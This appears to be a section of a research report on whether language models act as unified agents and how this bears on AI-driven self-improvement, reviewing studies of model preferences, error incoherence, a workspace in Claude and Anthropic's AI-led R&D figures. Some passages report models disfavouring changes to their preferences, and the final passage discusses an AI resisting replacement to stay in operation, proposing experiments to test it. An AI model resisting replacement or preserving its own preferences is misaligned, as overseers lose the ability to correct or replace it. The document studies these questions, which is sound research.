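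They then looked for a single ranking that could explain the choices. In their formula, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

The function Φ turns the result into a probability, giving 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 98% for 2. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart, and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

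Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

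The models answered each question separately, so they could not have stayed consistent by remembering their earlier answers. More capable models also had rankings more similar to one another's. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same data. So even models from rival companies might agree on a lot.

One objection is that the test forced the models to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so on between 48.2% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences, depending on the model. Many of the preferences in a forced ranking may therefore be very weak. But indifference alone can't explain the small number of cycles, because a model that picked at random would have produced many more.

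Ranking options consistently also doesn't guarantee consistent judgments of how much more one is worth than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate how much a user would pay for various items. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. These judgments were about users' preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

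A more serious objection is that a model's ranking of outcomes may have little effect on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of a separate set of choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Other language models judged which text was better without being told about the promised outcome.

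| Change in the instructions | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to perform well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. A conscientious translator might also work equally hard for a charity she likes and one she doesn't, so steady quality doesn't prove that a worker has no goals. But the models wrote better texts when urged to perform well, so they could have done the same to get the outcomes they had ranked high, and they didn't. They may have treated the sponsor as fictional. The harmful outcomes did affect their work, perhaps because developers train models to avoid helping with harm.

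A better test for an improvement loop would have separate copies of a model choose how to train its successor. Each copy would choose between a method that produced higher test scores and one that preserved the current model's preferences. If copies that had never communicated kept giving up higher scores to preserve those preferences, they would be acting as one agent with an interest in what its successor preferred. Mazeika and colleagues found a hint of such an interest, since larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had changed. They add that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

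### Do long tasks bring out a steady aim?

A unified agent would also have to pursue its goals steadily through a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 13, while another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. The average squared error is 9 in both cases. The first model's error is all bias, because it gives the same wrong answer every time. The second model's error is all variance, because its answers vary but average 10. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

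The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain some of this, but the pattern remained when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

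The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though that second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably not look like the pursuit of a stable goal.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A machine whose only failures were random errors on one task in a million would have very high error-incoherence and still be extremely good at reaching a goal. A rock, which does the same thing whatever happens, would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply, a member of the research team agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the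 claims about superintelligence went too far.

Other critics dispute what the experiments measured. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the score combines failures with different causes and remedies. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. On the tasks with a bias score, people had decided which answers were right, so that score measures how far a model strays from their target and can't show whether the model has a goal of its own.

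Inconsistent errors may even help an improvement loop. Suppose each of a model's attempts to improve a program has an independent 10% chance of success. Thirty attempts then have a 96% chance of producing at least one useful change, which a reliable test can identify. A model that makes the same mistake every time will never succeed. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers.

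But they point out that actions in the world often can't be undone. A laboratory can try thirty versions of a program in an afternoon and keep the best, but it can't do the same with five-year research plans. So a steady aim matters more for choosing a research direction than for repairing code. Researchers could study this by having a model attempt the same month-long project many times. If the failed attempts went wrong in unrelated ways, that would be evidence against a common aim. If they all drifted towards whatever was easiest to measure, that would show a consistent tendency, though the way the researchers set the task might have caused it.

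### A shared workspace

Even if a model's attempts differ, its parts might work closely together within each attempt. According to global workspace theory, the human brain has many specialised systems, and we become conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. For example, you can describe and change your plan for a shopping trip, but you usually can't describe how your brain is adjusting your posture. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses these examples to introduce a search for a similar workspace in Claude.

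A language model chooses its next token, a word or part of a word, by passing a long list of numbers through many layers of calculation, and each layer adds to those numbers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched the numbers for patterns that make the model more likely to use a particular word, immediately or later. They averaged the effects over a thousand texts to find patterns that make a word available generally, not just in one context. They call the part of the model's activity made up of a few such patterns at a time the *J-space*.

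In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model was about to answer "Soccer", but when they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". They then divided the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically held only 6–7% of the variation, but replacing it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the outside part.

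Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a case that shows how limited this kind of unity is. While a language model was reading a Spanish passage, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello". But it continued the passage in Spanish, so part of its processing was still treating the text as Spanish.

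Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, regard Gurnee and colleagues' discovery as a landmark, but they also stress how the model differs from a brain. The brain keeps information active through loops between its regions, whereas a language model's calculation for each token runs in one direction. A conversation doesn't change the model's long-term connections, so they think the model probably lacks any sense of being the same self over time. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the brain's whole architecture, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

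A shared workspace makes it more reasonable to call the model a single system while it produces a token. It doesn't make the model a single agent, because parts of a system can share information without sharing a goal. To test whether the workspace supports lasting aims, researchers could remove the pattern that represents a project's goal early in a long task and see whether later decisions stop serving that goal. They would also have to check whether the model could recover the goal by rereading its instructions.

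### Who improves AI now?

Language models with this partial unity already do research on their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so outside researchers would need to check the estimate.

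Anthropic also reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This is compatible with the 26%, because leading a share of the work is different from speeding up the whole. Suppose machines took over 26% of the time needed for a 100-day project and did their part instantly. The project would still take 74 days, so the pace would rise by only about 35%. (Machines might also help with the other 74 days, but people would then have to measure that help separately.)

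Cunningham and colleagues concluded in the same month that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Such a loop dies down unless people keep adding something from outside, such as ideas or more computers, just as a nuclear pile does when each neutron produces, on average, fewer than one new neutron. The loop can still be useful because it amplifies whatever people add.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* argued in late 2025 that attempts at self-improvement produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that people had produced every major new design of the previous three years. Anthropic's later figures suggest that machines now do more of the work than this account allowed, but they don't refute its main claim that no system has shown *sustained, autonomous* self-improvement. People still supervise the work at Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion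 counts against calling it self-sustaining.

Some of the paper's evidence against acceleration was weak from the start. One of its graphs shows smooth progress, but its author calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a formula that links computing power to performance, so it would look smooth even if AI had begun to speed up research in some other way. The paper also compares rising research spending with annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on a test with a maximum score must shrink as models approach that score.

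The loop at Anthropic fits the one-lineage reading of an intelligence explosion. Each model helps build the next through many separate pieces of work, and the people supervising that work combine the results. No single instance of a model has to last until the next model is built or want its successor to be better.

Whether this loop will accelerate is a separate question. A company could test it by randomly assigning either the newest model or the previous one to teams with similar research projects and equal staff and computing budgets, then repeating the comparison with each new generation. If each new model sped up research by a larger factor than the last, that would be evidence that the feedback was growing. If the factor stayed the same or shrank, models might keep improving without an explosion. Even with a growing factor, new models might not arrive much sooner if training still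 took months.

### What could a unified agent add?

The present loop may not need a unified agent inside the machines because people already provide much of the unity. A company sets research priorities, decides which tests count and remembers why it abandoned an idea last year. In this report's terms, the company is one agent even if its models are not. Anthropic's figures therefore show that a loop can run when people provide the common purpose, but they can't show that it would keep running if people stopped.

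A fixed test score could take over this role when the goal is to make a program faster. It is a poorer guide to whether to abandon a training method, because the benefits of a new method may not appear in any test for a year. A single system that kept its own records and worked towards one long-term goal might make such decisions better than a series of services that each saw a small part of the project. In the societies-of-thought experiment, arguing with itself helped one model solve short puzzles, which doesn't settle whether a single system would make these longer-term decisions better.

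Researchers could compare the two arrangements directly by giving a group of AI agents six months to improve a small language model, with no person choosing the direction. In one version, a single planning agent would remember the whole project and assign the work. In the other, separate services would follow fixed rules and pass results to one another. Both would use the same underlying model and amount of computing, and outsiders would judge the results with tests that neither group had seen. If the services did as well, that would be good evidence that a unified agent added little to projects of that length. If they fell behind, researchers could give them a shared memory to find out whether they had lacked a common goal or only good records.

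A unified agent might also slow the loop. A system with lasting goals could behave like Good's selfish machine and try to prevent its replacement. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that staying in operation can help a system finish almost any task, so it could resist replacement without a human fear of death. They add that not every capable system must behave this way. The six-month experiment could test for this behavior by offering the planning agent a better replacement halfway through and recording whether it handed over its work.
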